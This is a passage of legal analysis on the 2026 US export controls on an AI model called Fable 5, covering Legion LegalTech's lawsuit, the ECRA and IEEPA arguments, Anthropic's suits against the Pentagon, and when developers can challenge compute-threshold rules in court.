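On June 23, 2026, Legion LegalTech, an American legal technology company, sued over the June letter in federal court in Washington (No. 1:26-cv-02225). Legion was a customer of Anthropic, not the recipient of the letter. According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026), Legion said it had a contractual right to use Fable 5, which was "integral to building and operating its platform". Mayer Brown notes that Legion also had employees in Canada. Legion asked the court to vacate the order and sought a preliminary injunction that would have suspended it during the case.

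Legion claimed that the department had gone beyond what ECRA, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA, the main sanctions statute) and the Administrative Procedure Act (APA) allow. The APA, the usual basis for suing a federal agency, requires agencies to give notice of new rules and lets courts set aside decisions that are "arbitrary" or poorly explained.

The APA claim faced a serious obstacle because section 4821 of ECRA exempts functions under that law from most of the APA, including the parts on rulemaking and judicial review. A court therefore cannot strike down an export control just because the agency explained it badly. The same exemption would protect a training compute threshold that BIS had picked with little evidence. Cremean observes that policymakers drafted ECRA broadly so that agencies could interpret it expansively.

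A plaintiff can still argue that an agency acted entirely outside its statute, which lawyers call an ultra vires claim. In *Changji Esquel Textile v. Raimondo* (2022), a Chinese company argued that ECRA did not let the Commerce Department restrict exports to it over alleged forced labour. The D.C. Circuit, whose decisions bind the court where Legion sued, refused to suspend the restriction. It said such a claim requires showing that the agency plainly violated a specific, clear and mandatory prohibition in the statute. In 2025 the Supreme Court called this kind of claim a "Hail Mary pass", a desperate last throw in American football.

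Some objections to the June letter would have trouble meeting that standard. Even if the Harvard Law Review is right that using a chatbot releases no technology, the opposite reading is not necessarily a plain violation. The objection that agencies had not first identified the technology, as section 4817 requires, is stronger. But the government also relied on its military-intelligence rule, and a court could have upheld the letter if that rule alone justified it.

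Legion might also have invoked the Supreme Court's major questions doctrine, under which an agency needs clear authority from Congress for decisions of great economic and political importance. Mark and Scher expect the doctrine to impede approval regulation without a new statute. The government would reply that export control is a matter of national security, and that Justice Kavanaugh wrote in 2025 that the Court had never applied the doctrine in that area. That reply seems fair for controls on sending model weights to a foreign army, but less so for an order that led a company to switch off a product for everyone.

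Legion also argued that Fable 5 and its answers were "informational materials", according to the Harvard Law Review. The President cannot use IEEPA to block trade in such materials, which include books and films. In 2020 a judge in the same courthouse relied on this limit when he halted restrictions on TikTok. The Harvard Law Review treats the export regulations as lacking this limit, but section 4813(b) of ECRA forbids controls on items that this part of IEEPA protects, with some exceptions. Legion may therefore have had the specific prohibition it needed.

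The government had two decent responses. IEEPA's protection excludes some information that older export laws controlled, and the Treasury Department has long interpreted it to cover only material that exists at the time of the transaction. On that interpretation, the protection would not cover Fable 5's answers, which did not exist until somebody asked for them, even though the model itself existed in June 2026. It would also not cover a contract to supply the weights of a model that nobody has trained.

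The court never had to choose between these arguments, because the department lifted its controls on June 30, a week after Legion sued, and Legion had dropped the case by the end of July. Spencer Fane was the law firm that represented Legion. Its *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026) quotes one of the firm's lawyers, who said the case was about whether an agency can shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process".

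Lifting the controls did not have to end the case. A government that stops doing something after being sued must normally show that it is unlikely to do it again. In *FBI v. Fikre* (2024), the Supreme Court unanimously let a man's lawsuit continue even though officials had taken him off the No Fly List while it was under way. Legion could have argued that Commerce Secretary Lutnick could still restore the restrictions. But it had its product back, an injunction would have gained it little, and a test case would have been a poor use of a small company's money.

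### Anthropic's suits against the Pentagon

Anthropic negotiated over the export controls, but it had already gone to court over a separate dispute with the Defense Department. In February and March 2026, President Trump and Secretary Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk and told federal agencies to stop using its products. They also barred defence contractors from doing business with it, even on work unrelated to the military.

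A federal judge in California ruled for Anthropic in August and called the company's designation as a supply chain risk "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*). In its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the US District Court for the Northern District of California wrote of the government's written justification, "The record is slim." In a parallel case in September, a divided panel of the D.C. Circuit found that the Pentagon was justified in citing national security to exclude Claude from its supply chain (Law360, *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's Security Risk Suit Against DOD*). Anthropic asked the full court to rehear that case on October 13, and the request was still pending in November (Krumins and Ligon 2026, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*).

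Neither case involves ECRA, but both are relevant to a developer that receives an export control letter. Courts are very reluctant to read a statute as barring constitutional claims, so a developer could probably still sue if it believed that officials had used a letter to punish it for its views. Its case would be stronger if the government had recorded little evidence of danger when it sent the letter. The D.C. Circuit's decision, however, suggests that judges there may accept a national security judgment about AI even when a court elsewhere finds the government's reasons weak. Most challenges to a Commerce Department letter could end up in Washington, where the department is based, though a developer in San Francisco could try to sue there.

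Rozenshtein found the legal authority for the export controls plausible. Reason's *The White House vs. Anthropic's New AI Model* (2026) reports that he had called the supply chain designation "legally dubious" in June.

### Suing before the model exists

A developer that wants to challenge a rule before it trains a model must show that the dispute is ripe. Since *Abbott Laboratories v. Gardner* (1967), courts have asked whether they can decide the legal issue now and how much waiting would hurt the plaintiff. They turn away cases that depend on future events that may never happen.

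A developer has a fairly good chance of getting an early court hearing on a compute threshold. For example, a company might have reserved a data center for a training run of 3 × 10^26 operations and agreed to deliver the weights to a customer in Brazil. It would know that a rule set at 10^26 will apply, and it would have to decide now whether to shrink the run or cancel the contract. A court could rule on BIS's power to set such a threshold without knowing what the model will do.

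The same company would probably be too early if it challenged a rule based on hacking ability, because its model might turn out to be harmless and the judge would have no test results to consider. The company could argue that uncertainty is already driving customers away, but courts are wary of treating that as enough, because almost any regulated business could say the same.

Courts sometimes hear speech claims sooner. In *City of Lakewood v. Plain Dealer* (1988), a newspaper wanted to put its racks on city pavements, and the Supreme Court let it challenge the city's permit system without first applying for a permit. The Court worried that people may censor themselves when an official can refuse permission for any reason. An open-weight developer could use this argument against a broad licensing rule if it persuaded the court that publishing weights is close enough to speech.

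A developer with an unreleased model may have to wait for a concrete government threat before a court will hear its challenge. Bernstein kept suing over the remaining encryption restrictions after the government relaxed its rules in 2000. In 2003 a judge dismissed the case and told him, in effect, to come back if the government made a concrete threat against him. But when the government acted against Anthropic, its action took effect at once and lasted 18 days, which is less time than many courts need to rule on a preliminary injunction.
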